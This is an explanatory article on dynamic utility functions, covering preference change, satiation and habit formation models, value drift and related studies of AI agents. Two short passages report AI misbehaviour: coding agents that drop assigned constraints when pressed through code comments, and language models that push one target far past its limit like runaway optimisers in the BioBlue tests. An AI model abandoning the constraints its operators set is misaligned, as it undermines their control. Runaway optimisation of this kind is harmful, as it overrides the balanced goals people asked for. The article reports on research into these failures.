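# Dynamic utility functions: choosing well when preferences change through experience and reflection

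## What it means for a utility function to change

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers usually hold that rule fixed and ask what a rational agent would choose under it. In a dynamic utility function, the numbers depend on the agent's past experience or present state of mind, so the same outcome can be worth more on one day than on another. The subject is studied in consumer economics, where the standard case is growing tired of a food, and in the philosophy of major decisions, such as whether to have a child.

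Suppose someone chooses an apple over an orange every day from Monday to Friday, then wants the orange on Saturday. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a version of this case in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* (2019), where boredom makes oranges attractive if, and only if, the week so far has been all apples. Her ranking of the two fruits reversed between Friday and Saturday, which looks like a change in values, but she might reply that she wanted variety all along. Armstrong makes room for that reply with meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to follow different tastes at different times. Whether she is right depends on what counts as the thing she prefers.

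### Preference, utility and the discounted utility model

To prefer A to B is to want A more than B. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) treats preferences as mental states that cause choices, while many economists use the word for patterns in what people choose. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, a person's switch to oranges is itself a change of preference and there is little more to ask, but if it is a mental state, we can ask what caused the switch. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, meaning the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under conditions like these, a utility function can represent the whole ranking.

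The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a university applicant who puts her chance of admission at 40%. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her, applying and being rejected is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than the 0 from not applying, so she should apply.

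For choices spread over time, the standard tool is the discounted utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937 in an article of five pages. Each period's consumption gets a utility, and the model adds the utilities up, with later ones counting for less. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, write it as a sum over periods t of δᵗ⁻¹ v(xₜ), which for n periods comes to:

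U(x₁, …, xₙ) = v(x₁) + δ v(x₂) + δ² v(x₃) + … + δⁿ⁻¹ v(xₙ)

Here xₜ is what the person consumes in period t, v turns one period's consumption into utility, and δ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. If δ is 0.9, utility two periods away counts for 0.81 of its full value.

The term v(xₜ) does not depend on earlier periods, so utility is "computed afresh" each time, as Baucells and Sarin put it. Suppose an apple is worth 5 and an orange 4. On Monday, the discounted value of Saturday's apple is about 2.95 and that of Saturday's orange is about 2.36. Discounting multiplies both values by the same factor, so it can never reverse their order, and a person who followed the formula with these numbers would choose the apple every time.

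Economists call this assumption consumption independence. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) give the example that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether they ate Italian last night. They see no compelling reason to accept the assumption, and the model's founders offered none. Samuelson himself wrote in 1952 that yesterday's wine could affect today's choice between wine and milk. Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the model from axioms in 1960, conceded that the assumption was not very realistic. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

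They also distinguish consumption independence from another assumption that economists often add for convenience, that v itself stays the same over time. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If only consumption independence fails, the same rule still applies every day, but it takes more inputs, so the value of Saturday's fruit depends on the week before as well as on the fruit itself. If v itself changes, a different rule replaces the old one. Either failure would produce the switch to oranges, and the term "dynamic utility function" covers both.

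### Four explanations of one choice

If a bystander sees only that the woman passes over an apple and takes an orange on Saturday, his observation is consistent with several histories.

She may have learned a fact. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a choice between two lottery tickets, one in each of the experimenter's hands. Most people would not care which they got until they were told that the left-hand ticket was the winner. They would then want that one, though they had wanted a winning ticket from the start. Similarly, the woman may have read that this week's apples carry a harmful mould. If the report turns out to be false, she will return to her old ranking at once.

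A person may also decline an apple because she ate two a minute ago. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (eighth edition, 1920), called this tendency the law of diminishing utility: each addition to a person's stock of a thing benefits him less than the one before. His tea drinker would pay ten shillings for a single pound of tea a year rather than go without, yet at two shillings a pound he buys ten pounds and declines an eleventh. His preferences are the same throughout. A single utility function v, curved so that each further unit adds less, describes all of these choices, and the discounted utility model can accommodate it.

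Five days of apples instead cause satiation, a temporary fall in the value of something because one has recently had it. Baucells and Sarin's examples are a rich dinner after a heavy lunch and a trip to Hawaii a year after a previous one. The effect fades quickly for some goods and slowly for others, so two weeks without apples should restore the woman's liking for them.

Satiation is closely related to diminishing utility, and the distinction between them depends partly on how time is divided into periods. Baucells and Sarin point out that two slices of cake now should be worth about the same as one slice now and another a few seconds later, but the discounted utility model does not give that result. Suppose the utility of each period is the square root of the number of slices eaten in it, and discounting is negligible over so short a gap. Two slices in one period are then worth √2, or about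 1.41, while one slice in each of two periods is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Models of satiation fix this by carrying a record of recent consumption from each period to the next.

Finally, she may have stopped caring for apples, so that the liking does not return after a fortnight even though she has learned nothing new about them. Marshall excluded such cases from his law by assuming that no time passes in which a person's tastes could change. Someone who hears more good music often comes to want more of it, but Marshall did not count this as an exception, because the listener is "not the same at the beginning as at the end". Baucells and Sarin, however, list classical music among habit-forming goods and model the growing taste with an extra term inside one stable formula. They attribute it to the listener's past consumption, without assuming that he has become a different person. His purchases of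 concert tickets could fit either description.

### Derived and fundamental preference change

The lottery ticket is an example of derived preference change, in which a person's wants change only because of new information about how to get what they already wanted. In a fundamental preference change, new information alone does not explain why the person's wants changed.

Strohmaier and Messerli make the distinction precise by asking what supports a preference. For example, wanting a winning ticket and believing that the left-hand ticket will win together justify wanting the left-hand ticket. A preference is fundamental if no other preference, combined with the person's beliefs, supports it in this way. They argue that some preferences must be fundamental, because a finite mind cannot store an endless chain of preferences and a chain that loops back on itself looks like circular reasoning.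 People do reach a stopping point in ordinary life, for example when they can only say that they like the smell of old books better than perfume.

The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that there are fundamental preferences, because even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a preference can rest on nothing further in the present circumstances even if it would disappear in others. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that a fundamental preference may be temporary and may change in response to new information.

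In their hardest example, an outgoing person receives a letter saying that someone she loved has died, and afterwards she no longer enjoys company. The information caused the change, but nothing in the letter, combined with what she wanted before, gives her a reason to avoid parties, so the change is fundamental. The classification depends on whether the information works as a reason, and we can't tell that from a record of what she learned and when.

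The two standard versions of decision theory distinguish derived from fundamental changes in utility differently. Leonard Savage's 1954 version divides a decision into acts, states of the world and consequences. It assigns probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, which together determine the ranking of acts. If the university applicant learns that her chance of admission is 30%, the expected utility of applying falls to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and she stays at home. If her chance remains 40% but getting in comes to be worth only 10 to her, the expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, and she also stays at home. In Savage's scheme, the loss of confidence appears in the probabilities and the loss of interest in the utilities, so a derived change is easy to tell from a fundamental one even when both lead to the same behaviour.

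They are easy to tell apart once someone has decided what the consequences are. If the consequence is "an orange", its utility rose between Friday and Saturday, but if it is "an orange after five days of apples", its utility may not have changed.

Richard Jeffrey's 1965 version has only propositions, with a single measure of desirability for all of them. The desirability of a proposition is the average value of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences uses the example of winning a trip to Florida, which is more or less attractive depending on the weather one expects. If the trip is worth 10 in good weather and −5 in a hurricane, and the chance of a hurricane is 10%, the desirability of winning is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. When the traveller learns that the hurricane is coming, the desirability of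 winning drops to −5. In general, the desirability of X after learning A is the old desirability of X and A together.

Here the value assigned to "I win the trip" has changed a great deal, although her tastes have not changed. A sudden dislike of beaches could also have changed that value. Jeffrey's theory does not list consequences separately, so to identify a change of taste one has to look at the values of complete possible worlds. Jeffrey's own model of preference change holds those values fixed and therefore covers only derived changes. This is partly why Strohmaier and Messerli base their distinction on the agent's psychology and on which of her preferences support which, so that it can work with either theory.

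Fundamental changes are also harder to calculate with. Conditioning on a fact gives one definite new ranking, but a fundamental change may not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C, then grows tired of A and comes to like C better. Her new order might be C, A, B or C, B, A. Knowing that she now prefers C to A does not determine where B goes, so a theorist also needs to know which brand moved.

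### What judges a choice when the values move

Decision theory evaluates a choice by the agent's values, and satiation doesn't change that. On Monday the woman can plan a week of mixed fruit because a single standard, which includes her liking for variety, applies to every day of it. She can still get the plan wrong by mispredicting what she will want. Armstrong describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but mistakenly expects to want apples tomorrow. He takes this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time instead of at one moment. But the woman's mistake would be about a fact, because there is a correct answer about what she will want.

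A fundamental change in values can leave a person without a single standard for judging their options. In the Open for Debate post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew first considers whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain is and how much one values staying dry and having one's hands free. He then considers adopting a child. Some people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child become devoted to it once the child arrives. Emigration may have a similar effect, since research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values move towards those of the society they join.

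Suppose that a woman's present values favour remaining childless, but the values she would have as a mother favour having the child. Even if she knew for certain that her values would change this way, she would have two rankings of the same two lives and, so far, no reason to prefer one ranking to the other. Pettigrew asks whether she should use the values she has when she decides, the values she will have when the effects arrive, or something else. Which values to use in making a choice that changes them is the central problem for any theory of choice with a dynamic utility function.

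### Value drift

Value drift is a change in an agent's fundamental values that its earlier values did not call for. For example, a man's values drift if he cares a little less about honesty each year without ever deciding to. Becoming more patient because he wanted to would not count as drift.

Many writers use the term "value drift" more loosely. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Value drift* applies it to any change in the values of an individual or a community, and adds that drift can be welcome, since people may grow wiser. *Value drift* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, covers both people and AI systems and says that nobody originally intended the change in many cases. *Corporate Value Drift* (2026), a blog post, extends the idea to companies, whose conduct depends on investors, staff culture, leadership and regulation as well as on the official mission.

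Philosophers who take preferences to be states of mind generally deny that institutions and machines have them, even though one can interpret the behaviour of both as choice. Researchers who study drift in AI systems therefore measure behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define drift as a shift in the values a language model expresses over the course of training. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at successive points in training and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 within about the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral stance and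 raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Drift in this sense includes shifts that the developers wanted.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three models constraints to follow during programming tasks, then used comments to press the models to break them. The models readily abandoned constraints that conflicted with security or privacy and tended to keep constraints that protected security or privacy. Violations generally became more frequent as the arguments accumulated. In most of these cases, the model dropped an assigned goal and kept a stronger disposition, which is nearly the reverse of value drift in the strict sense. Grok Code Fast 1 did move away from privacy under pressure, but a model that had never given privacy much weight would have behaved the same way.

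## How satiation and habit change the best choice

Baucells and Sarin add two quantities to the discounted utility model so that one day's consumption can affect the next. The satiation level reflects how much of a good a person has had recently, and it fades quickly. The habit level is the amount the person is used to and compares current consumption with, and it changes slowly. With both in the formula, a person can have good reason to pass over the good they like best, even though the formula never changes.

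### The equations

Write xₜ for consumption in period t, rₜ for the habit level and yₜ for the satiation level. The utility of period t is:

v(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ) − v(yₜ)

The graph of v climbs steeply at first and then flattens. A person starts the period at the point yₜ on the curve. Consumption above the habit level moves them to the right, and their utility is the height they gain. A person who starts far to the right gains little from another unit because the curve is flatter there. A person who consumes exactly the habit level does not move and gets zero utility, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction.

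After each period, both levels change:

rₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + (1 − α)rₜ

yₜ₊₁ = γ(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which habits form. If α is 1, the habit level is last period's consumption. If α is 0.05, someone who starts consuming one unit every period needs about 14 periods for their habit level to get halfway to one unit. The parameter γ, also between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that survives into the next period. Total utility is the discounted sum of every period's utility, as before.

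Setting γ to 0 removes satiation and leaves a pure habit model with utility v(xₜ − rₜ), which Baucells and Sarin take from Luc Wathieu's work in the 1990s. Setting α to 0, with no initial habit, leaves the pure satiation model, v(yₜ + xₜ) − v(yₜ), which *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) proposed earlier. Setting both to 0 gives the discounted utility model. The satiation model also matches discounted utility when periods are so far apart that no satiation carries over.

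The satiation term also solves the problem of the two slices of cake. When the slices are eaten seconds apart, γ is close to 1 and α is close to 0. The first slice raises utility from √0 to √1, a gain of 1, and leaves a satiation level of about 1. The second raises it from √1 to √2, a gain of 0.41, so the total is 1.41, the same as for two slices eaten together. Baucells and Sarin call this property local substitution and prove it for the combined model. The pure habit model lacks this property because a habit can't form in a few seconds, so the second slice would again be worth 1.

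Local substitution also requires satiation in this model to depend on consumption above the habit level rather than on total consumption. Habit therefore reduces satiation. With α at 0.05 and γ at 0.2, a unit consumed in period 1 raises the satiation level by 0.2 in period 2 and by 0.03 in period 3, and lowers it very slightly in period 4. Baucells and Sarin use this effect of habit to explain why a practised listener can spend a whole day on classical music when a beginner would soon have had enough.

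### When the better good is the wrong choice

In Baucells and Sarin's example, a person has one of two dinners, A or B, each evening. A has a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3. Dinner A has α = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, while B produces neither habit nor satiation and so adds 0.333 each time the person has it. There is no discounting. For a gain, the function v is the square root of the gain, and for a loss, it is −2.25 times the square root of the loss's size. This shape comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses from a reference point.

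On the first evening A is worth 2/3 × √1 = 0.667, twice as much as B. It leaves a habit level of 0.05 and a satiation level of 0.2. On the second evening the two dinners compare as follows:

A: 2/3 × (√1.15 − √0.2) = 0.417

B: 0.333 + 2/3 × (√0.15 − √0.2) = 0.293

The bracket in the second line is negative because the person has begun to get used to A and slightly dislikes going without it. A is still clearly better, and if there are only two evenings, the best plan is AA, with a total of 1.08, followed by BA, with 1.00.

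The best choice for the second evening changes if there is a third. After AA, the habit level is 0.0975 and the satiation level is 0.23, so A is worth 0.390 on the third evening. After AB, the levels have fallen to 0.0475 and 0.03, so A is worth 0.545. The plan AAA totals 0.667 + 0.417 + 0.390, or about 1.47, while ABA totals 0.667 + 0.293 + 0.545, or about 1.51, and none of the other six plans does better. B is therefore the best choice for the second evening when one more dinner follows, even though the person's past and the formula are the same as in the two-evening case.

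Over ten evenings there are 1,024 possible plans. Baucells and Sarin compare three of them.

| Plan | Sequence | Total utility | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better dinner each evening | AAAAAAAAAA | 3.91 | 88th |
| The best plan | ABABABAAAA | 4.16 | 1st |
| Simple alternation | ABABABABAA | 4.12 | 4th |

A person who compares the two dinners each evening always finds A better, although its utility drops from 0.67 to 0.32 by the end. The best plan alternates at first and then settles on A. Skipping A reduces utility by only 0.04 on the second evening, but under simple alternation it reduces utility by about 0.24 on the eighth, because the habit has grown. Skipping A also helps less near the end, because fewer evenings remain to enjoy the recovery from satiation. Without satiation, A every evening would be best, and without habit, the best plan would be the simple alternation in the table's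 last row.

Baucells and Sarin call the results of choosing one evening at a time "substantially inferior". The description is fair because 87 other plans beat the resulting one, but that plan's total is only 6% below the best. It matters more in practice that simple alternation comes within 1% of the best total and requires no calculation. Baucells and Sarin compare alternation to everyday rules such as tennis on Wednesday and golf on Saturday.

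Some evidence suggests that people choose in the way the table's first row describes. Itamar Simonson found in 1990 that people who pick one item at a time tend to repeat their choice, while those who pick for several occasions at once favour variety. Baucells and Sarin attribute this to narrow bracketing, the habit of treating each choice separately, which hides the effect of today's dinner on tomorrow's. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010), the journal version of the model, they also attribute it to projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble present ones.

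### Variety or loyalty

Satiation favours variety and habit favours repetition, so the best number of goods to use depends on which is stronger. Baucells and Sarin consider three identical goods, with γ at 0.2. The best plan is to rotate through all three if α is 0.01 or less, alternate between any two if α is 0.05, and stay with one if α is 0.1 or more.

Each good a person takes up creates a habit level, so an evening without that good can count as a loss. With α at 0.1, someone who alternates between two of the goods does well at first, but by the sixth period they lose 1.04 from the good they skip and gain only 0.88 from the one they have. A person who foresees this will avoid starting the second habit. Baucells and Sarin mention parents who try to keep their children from acquiring expensive or time-consuming pursuits.

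The example also shows how people who start with the same tastes can end up with different ones. All three options are equally good at the start, so the first choice may be an accident, but afterwards each person has a reason to continue with what they picked. Baucells and Sarin suggest favourite sports teams, cuisines and hobbies as examples.

The exact values of α at which the plan changes are specific to this example. In *Optimal consumption sequences under habit formation and satiation*, Dubra, Egozcue and Fuentes García (2019) extend the analysis to many goods and many periods. They find that when habit matters more than satiation and the person must consume something in every period, staying with one good is optimal for certain S-shaped value functions, which curve in opposite directions for gains and losses. The case for staying with one good is weaker if the person may also abstain,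 because it is then optimal only for certain value functions made of straight segments.

### The best path of consumption over time

The model also applies to dividing a fixed amount of consumption across periods. Under the discounted utility model without discounting, the best choice is to consume the same amount in each period. A person with 21 units and five periods should consume 4.2 units in each.

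With satiation but no habit, the best path is U-shaped. Suppose v is the square root and γ is 0.25. The best division of the 21 units is then 4, 3, 3, 3 and 8. The person starts the first period with no satiation, so a larger helping is worthwhile. They start each middle period at a satiation level of 1, so three more units add √4 − √1 = 1 to utility. The last helping can be large because there is no later period for its satiation to spoil. The utilities are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 7, compared with about 6.89 for the flat path.

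In *Everything in Moderation*, Baucells and Zhao (2020) studied how to schedule services such as concerts for customers who become satiated. Darden, the business school where Baucells teaches, summarises the practical advice as a high-low-high pattern, with a strong opening, a calmer middle and a grand finale. In the model, consuming less for a while restores the capacity to enjoy more later. Baucells and Zhao call this reason for the calmer middle the de-satiation motive. For the same reason, two separate three-day holidays should give more pleasure than one six-day holiday.

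With habit alone, the best plan is to consume less at first and more later. If a person has 15 units for two periods, α is 0.5 and they start with no habit, consuming 7.5 units in each period gives √7.5 + √3.75, or about 4.68, because the first period's consumption creates a habit level of 3.75, which is subtracted from consumption in the second. The best division is 4 units and then 11, because consuming less at first keeps the habit level down to 2 and raises the total to √4 + √9 = 5.

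Baucells and Sarin prove that when both satiation and habit are present, the best consumption path generally rises, except possibly at the first step. The proof assumes no discounting, no satiation or habit at the start, and a suitably curved v, such as the square root. In one of their examples, a person chooses between two equally good things in each period and decides how much to have. The best plan alternates between the two for all ten periods while the quantity grows from 3.84 to 19.30. A diner following such a plan would change restaurants every night and spend more over time. Baucells and Sarin expect the rise to be less steep for people who do not know how many periods they have, as is true of most people planning for a lifetime.

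Someone who consumes one unit in every period eventually has a habit level of one, and their utility falls to zero. If α is 0, no habit forms. With γ at 0.2, the satiation level then settles at 0.25, and each further unit continues to give √1.25 − √0.25, or about 0.62. Baucells and Sarin call goods with a small α "basic goods" and include food, shelter, sleep and the company of friends among them. They suggest giving these a larger share of one's resources and choosing a few habit-forming goods with care. This advice follows from the equations if the classification is right, but they support the classification with everyday observation and a remark by Adam Smith about the narrow capacity of the stomach, not with measurements of α.

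### Craving

In the combined model, a person's enjoyment of a good can fall while their desire for it rises, or the reverse. Baucells and Sarin measure desire by willingness to pay, which is the utility of having one unit minus the utility of having none. This equals v(1 + y − r) − v(y − r), so it depends only on y − r, the gap between satiation and habit. The table shows enjoyment and willingness to pay for someone who has one unit in every period, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2.

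| Period | Habit level r | Satiation level y | Utility from the unit | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.54 |

Enjoyment falls throughout. Willingness to pay falls at first, because satiation builds up faster than habit, and then rises above its starting level. By the fourth period, having the unit is worth only 0.51, but going without it would leave the person worse off by 1.03, so most of what the person would pay is to avoid that loss. The economic theory of rational addiction starts from a similar link between past consumption and present desire.

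In Baucells and Sarin's table of examples, willingness to pay peaks at about 2.45, when satiation is 0.75 units below the habit level. It falls to about 0.41 when satiation is one unit above the habit level and to 1.16 when satiation is 1.5 units below it. Baucells and Sarin compare this to food, which people want most when they are moderately hungry and less when they are full or have fasted for a long time.

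The satiation level can also become negative when a person goes without something they are used to. Baucells and Sarin interpret this as craving, an accumulated unmet need. Consumption then starts on the steep part of the curve below zero, and the relief adds to the pleasure. In one example, with α at 0.3 and γ at 0.5, a person has 100 units and wants the most intense single experience possible. Consuming all 100 at once gives a utility of √100 = 10. It is better to consume 26 units, then nothing for four periods, then the other 74. By the last period the satiation level is about −2.65 and the habit level 1.87, so consuming the 74 units gives √69.5 + 2.25 × √2.65, or about 12.

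Reaching that peak takes four periods of going without, each with negative utility, and total utility over all six periods is only about 6.4, well below the 10 from having everything at once. Baucells and Sarin note that peaks dominate people's memories of an experience, but they doubt that it is rational to plan for them.

### Where the model comes from and what it takes for granted

The habit half of the model is much older than the satiation half. Robert Pollak put habits into the theory of consumer demand in 1970 by letting past purchases affect what a household wants now. In 1973 Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal added habits to the theory of economic growth by making the benefit of a society's consumption depend on an average of its past consumption. Mitra and Nishimura (2006), in *Intertemporally dependent preferences and optimal dynamic behavior*, studied economies in which consumption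 in one period makes consumption in the next more valuable. They found that the best path in some cases fluctuates forever, whereas it would move steadily towards a resting point if the periods were independent.

In their 2007 working paper, Baucells and Sarin chose their equations because these gave sensible results, local substitution in particular. They left for later work the task of finding axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when the formula describes them. Rozen (2010) supplied axioms for habit in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*. Her central idea is weaning, in which a particular stream of extra consumption can compensate for an acquired habit, so that the person ranks their options as they would have without the habit. Rozen shows in the working-paper version that the resulting preferences are dynamically consistent, so a later self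 who has learned nothing new has no reason to reject the earlier self's plan.

*On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* (He, Dyer and Butler, 2013) covers both effects together. Its main condition, shifted difference independence, yields a general model in which habit and satiation can take many mathematical forms. Further conditions narrow these to linear rules of the kind Baucells and Sarin use. Baucells and Zhao later gave a new set of axioms for satiation and showed how to work out a person's parameters from their preferences, including their initial satiation level and the rate at which it fades. Baucells and Zhao say nobody had known how to do this before.

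Axioms make a model's assumptions explicit, but only evidence can show whether people satisfy them. The evidence on habit was thin for a long time. In *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, Zhou (2020) notes that economists relied on habit formation throughout macroeconomics and finance while its existence was still disputed, and offers new support from survey experiments. Purchase records have a more basic limitation: they can't separate habit from anticipation, where expected future consumption affects present utility. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) proved that without assumptions about the form of the utility function, the two theories place the same restrictions on what people buy, so a consumer's purchases can rule out both theories together but can't favour one over the other.

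The equations also assume that each good has its own satiation level, so eating apples for a week doesn't change the appeal of pears. Satiation and habit levels each rise as fast as they fall, although Baucells and Sarin suspect that people get used to luxury faster than they get used to losing it. The basic version also treats consumption as finished when the period ends. This is wrong for a tennis lesson, whose benefit lasts and makes the next lesson more useful, so they add a term for how fast the learning fades. The best time for the second lesson is then when the player still remembers the first but has rested from it.

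The most important assumption in a theory of changing utility is that utilities from different periods can be added. To conclude that ABA is better than AAA, we have to treat 0.545 on the third evening as the same kind of quantity as 0.417 on the second, even though the diner's satiation and habit levels have changed by then. This is easy to accept for dinners but harder for a person whose habits have developed over ten years, and the equations are the same in both cases.

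### Learning someone else's satiation

A music service that picks songs for a listener has the same planning problem as the diner, except that the listener's parameters are unknown. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and learns about rewards only from the options it tries. In the classic version, each option's average reward stays the same. In this version, an option with base reward b and satiation level s gives a reward of b − λs, where λ is the listener's sensitivity to repetition. The satiation level follows almost the same rule as in the pure satiation model. Each period, it equals γ times its previous value, plus γ if the program has just chosen that option, plus random noise.

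The program can make the same mistake as the diner. Suppose that song 1 has a base reward of 1 and song 2 has a base reward of 1.75, with γ at 0.5, λ at 1 and no noise. Playing song 2 three times gives 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Song 1 would also give 1 in the third period, so a program that always picks the best song of the moment gets 4 whichever it chooses then. Playing song 2, then song 1, then song 2 again gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25. Liu and colleagues also proved that always picking the best song of the moment is optimal if there is no noise and all the songs have the same parameters. The program then plays the songs in rotation, as the consumer with three identical goods and very weak habits does.

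When the parameters differ, finding the best plan becomes slow. Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to compute it for five options and 30 periods. Planning only a few periods ahead took less than two seconds and gave a similar reward. Simple alternation likewise nearly matched the best plan for ten dinners.

To learn unknown parameters, their algorithm first plays each option many times in a row and records how fast the reward declines. It then estimates γ and λ from the decline and uses the estimates to plan ahead. They measured its performance by regret, the reward it loses compared with a planner who knows the parameters and starts each stretch of periods from the same satiation levels. Over T periods, regret grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average loss per period shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Dividing it by ten takes about a thousand times as many periods. The learning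 phase is also unpleasant for the listener, because the algorithm has to repeat songs to measure how easily people get bored of them. With 400 periods and five songs, it spends about 54 periods on this phase and plays each song about 11 times in a row.

Liu and colleagues include nothing like the habit level. They mention brand loyalty, where an option becomes more rewarding with use, as a subject for later research. They also leave out satiation that spreads between similar options, so in their model a diner who tires of one pizzeria still likes the others as much as before.

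### AI agents and goals with a target level

Some goals have a point past which more is harmful, as with body temperature or blood sugar. Biologists use the term homeostasis for keeping such a quantity near its target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue such goals over many steps. They ran each test ten times on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run.

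In the simplest homeostatic test, each of two models chose how much to eat at each step while random changes pushed a bodily level up or down. A model gained one point for each unit eaten and lost ten for each unit of distance from the target, but only when the distance was more than 10. Both models did well, eating when the level was low and waiting when it was high.

When they had two separate bodily levels to manage, both models sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for several steps, then began to overfeed the second level. By step 99 it was choosing 325 units at a time, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. That step earned 325 points for eating and lost almost 110,000 for excess. The model received both figures and the full history of the run, and it kept the first level within about 10 of its target for most of that time.

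Another test used two goals with diminishing returns and no upper limit, which is closer to the dinners. The model could distribute up to 10 units per step between two stores, which began at 110 and 120. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a balanced split, gradually favoured the first store and put everything into it from step 11 onwards, finishing with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. Under the test's logarithmic formula, this result was worth about 254 points, compared with about 337 for an even split of 615 in each. The test also penalised imbalance, and the penalty reached 460 points in the last step alone. Telling the models that balance was beneficial reduced these failures but did not end them.

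Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser, a system that pushes one quantity as high as it can regardless of the effect on everything else. They suggest several possible causes. Training may have taught the models to add up separate rewards with fixed weights, which often makes putting everything into one goal look best. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training with curved functions, such as the square root or the logarithm, which remove that incentive. A model may also copy the pattern of its own recent answers.

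The records of the runs fit the second explanation better. GPT-4o mini's runaway choices went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and more than sixty steps later they were still rising by five each time. In a run of the balancing test, its split went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and on to 0 and 10, where it stayed. In a third test, on harvesting a renewable crop, it repeated the sequence 2, 3, 4 even when the crop was at its maximum. An agent that wanted as much as possible would have taken more. These look like number patterns that the model continued after they had stopped serving any goal. If so, we can learn little from the runs about what the model values. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected the examples by reading the logs and report no failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was even in these two models, and they did not test newer ones.

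Agents can also fall short of a target. *Push Your Agent* (2026) asked language-model agents to find a set number of distinct items, and many that could find 10 failed when asked for 50 or 100. GPT-4.1 mini, run with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, reached the target in 8% of runs, and 92% of its submissions repeated earlier items. Adding a general-purpose memory cut the repeats to 47%, but the agent then stopped too early in 58% of runs. The paper's own method, StateQGP, eliminated the repeats and raised the success rate to 72%.

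## Whether a changing utility is a fixed one described differently

In the equations for satiation and habit, the value of a dinner changes from evening to evening while the formula stays the same. Some economists hold that every apparent change of utility works like this. Their argument has four premises:

1. A utility function gives numbers to outcomes, and the description of an outcome may include anything, including the agent's past and present state of mind.
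2. Whenever an agent seems to value the same thing differently on two occasions, her past or her state of mind differs between them.
3. On a full description, then, the two occasions offer different outcomes.
4. A function can give different numbers to different outcomes without changing.

The conclusion is that one fixed function can cover every choice the agent makes.

The premises are hard to deny, since the agent is older on the second occasion even if nothing else has happened in between. The woman in the earlier example took "an apple after four days of apples" on Friday and "an orange after five days of apples" on Saturday, and a single table can hold a number for each. But a table that matches all her choices may still differ from the standard by which she judged her future on Monday, so the argument shows only that some fixed function exists, not that she held it all along.

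### Stable tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". This goes further than the argument above, because it gives everyone the same utility function. Their reason was practical, since economists who assume fixed tastes have to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes to explain a change in behaviour, instead of stopping at a change in tastes.

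On their theory, people do not get utility directly from what they buy. They combine purchases with time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as the appreciation of music, and utility depends on these:

U = U(M, Z), where M = M(t, S)

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else, t is time spent listening and S is the skill built up by past listening, a form of "consumption capital". Suppose that appreciation equals hours multiplied by skill. A beginner with a skill of 1 needs an hour to produce one unit. Once his skill reaches 2, he needs only half an hour, so he consumes more appreciation, as people usually do when a price falls. Marshall had said that such a listener was no longer the same man. Stigler and Becker reply that his tastes are the same and only the time he needs to produce appreciation has changed.

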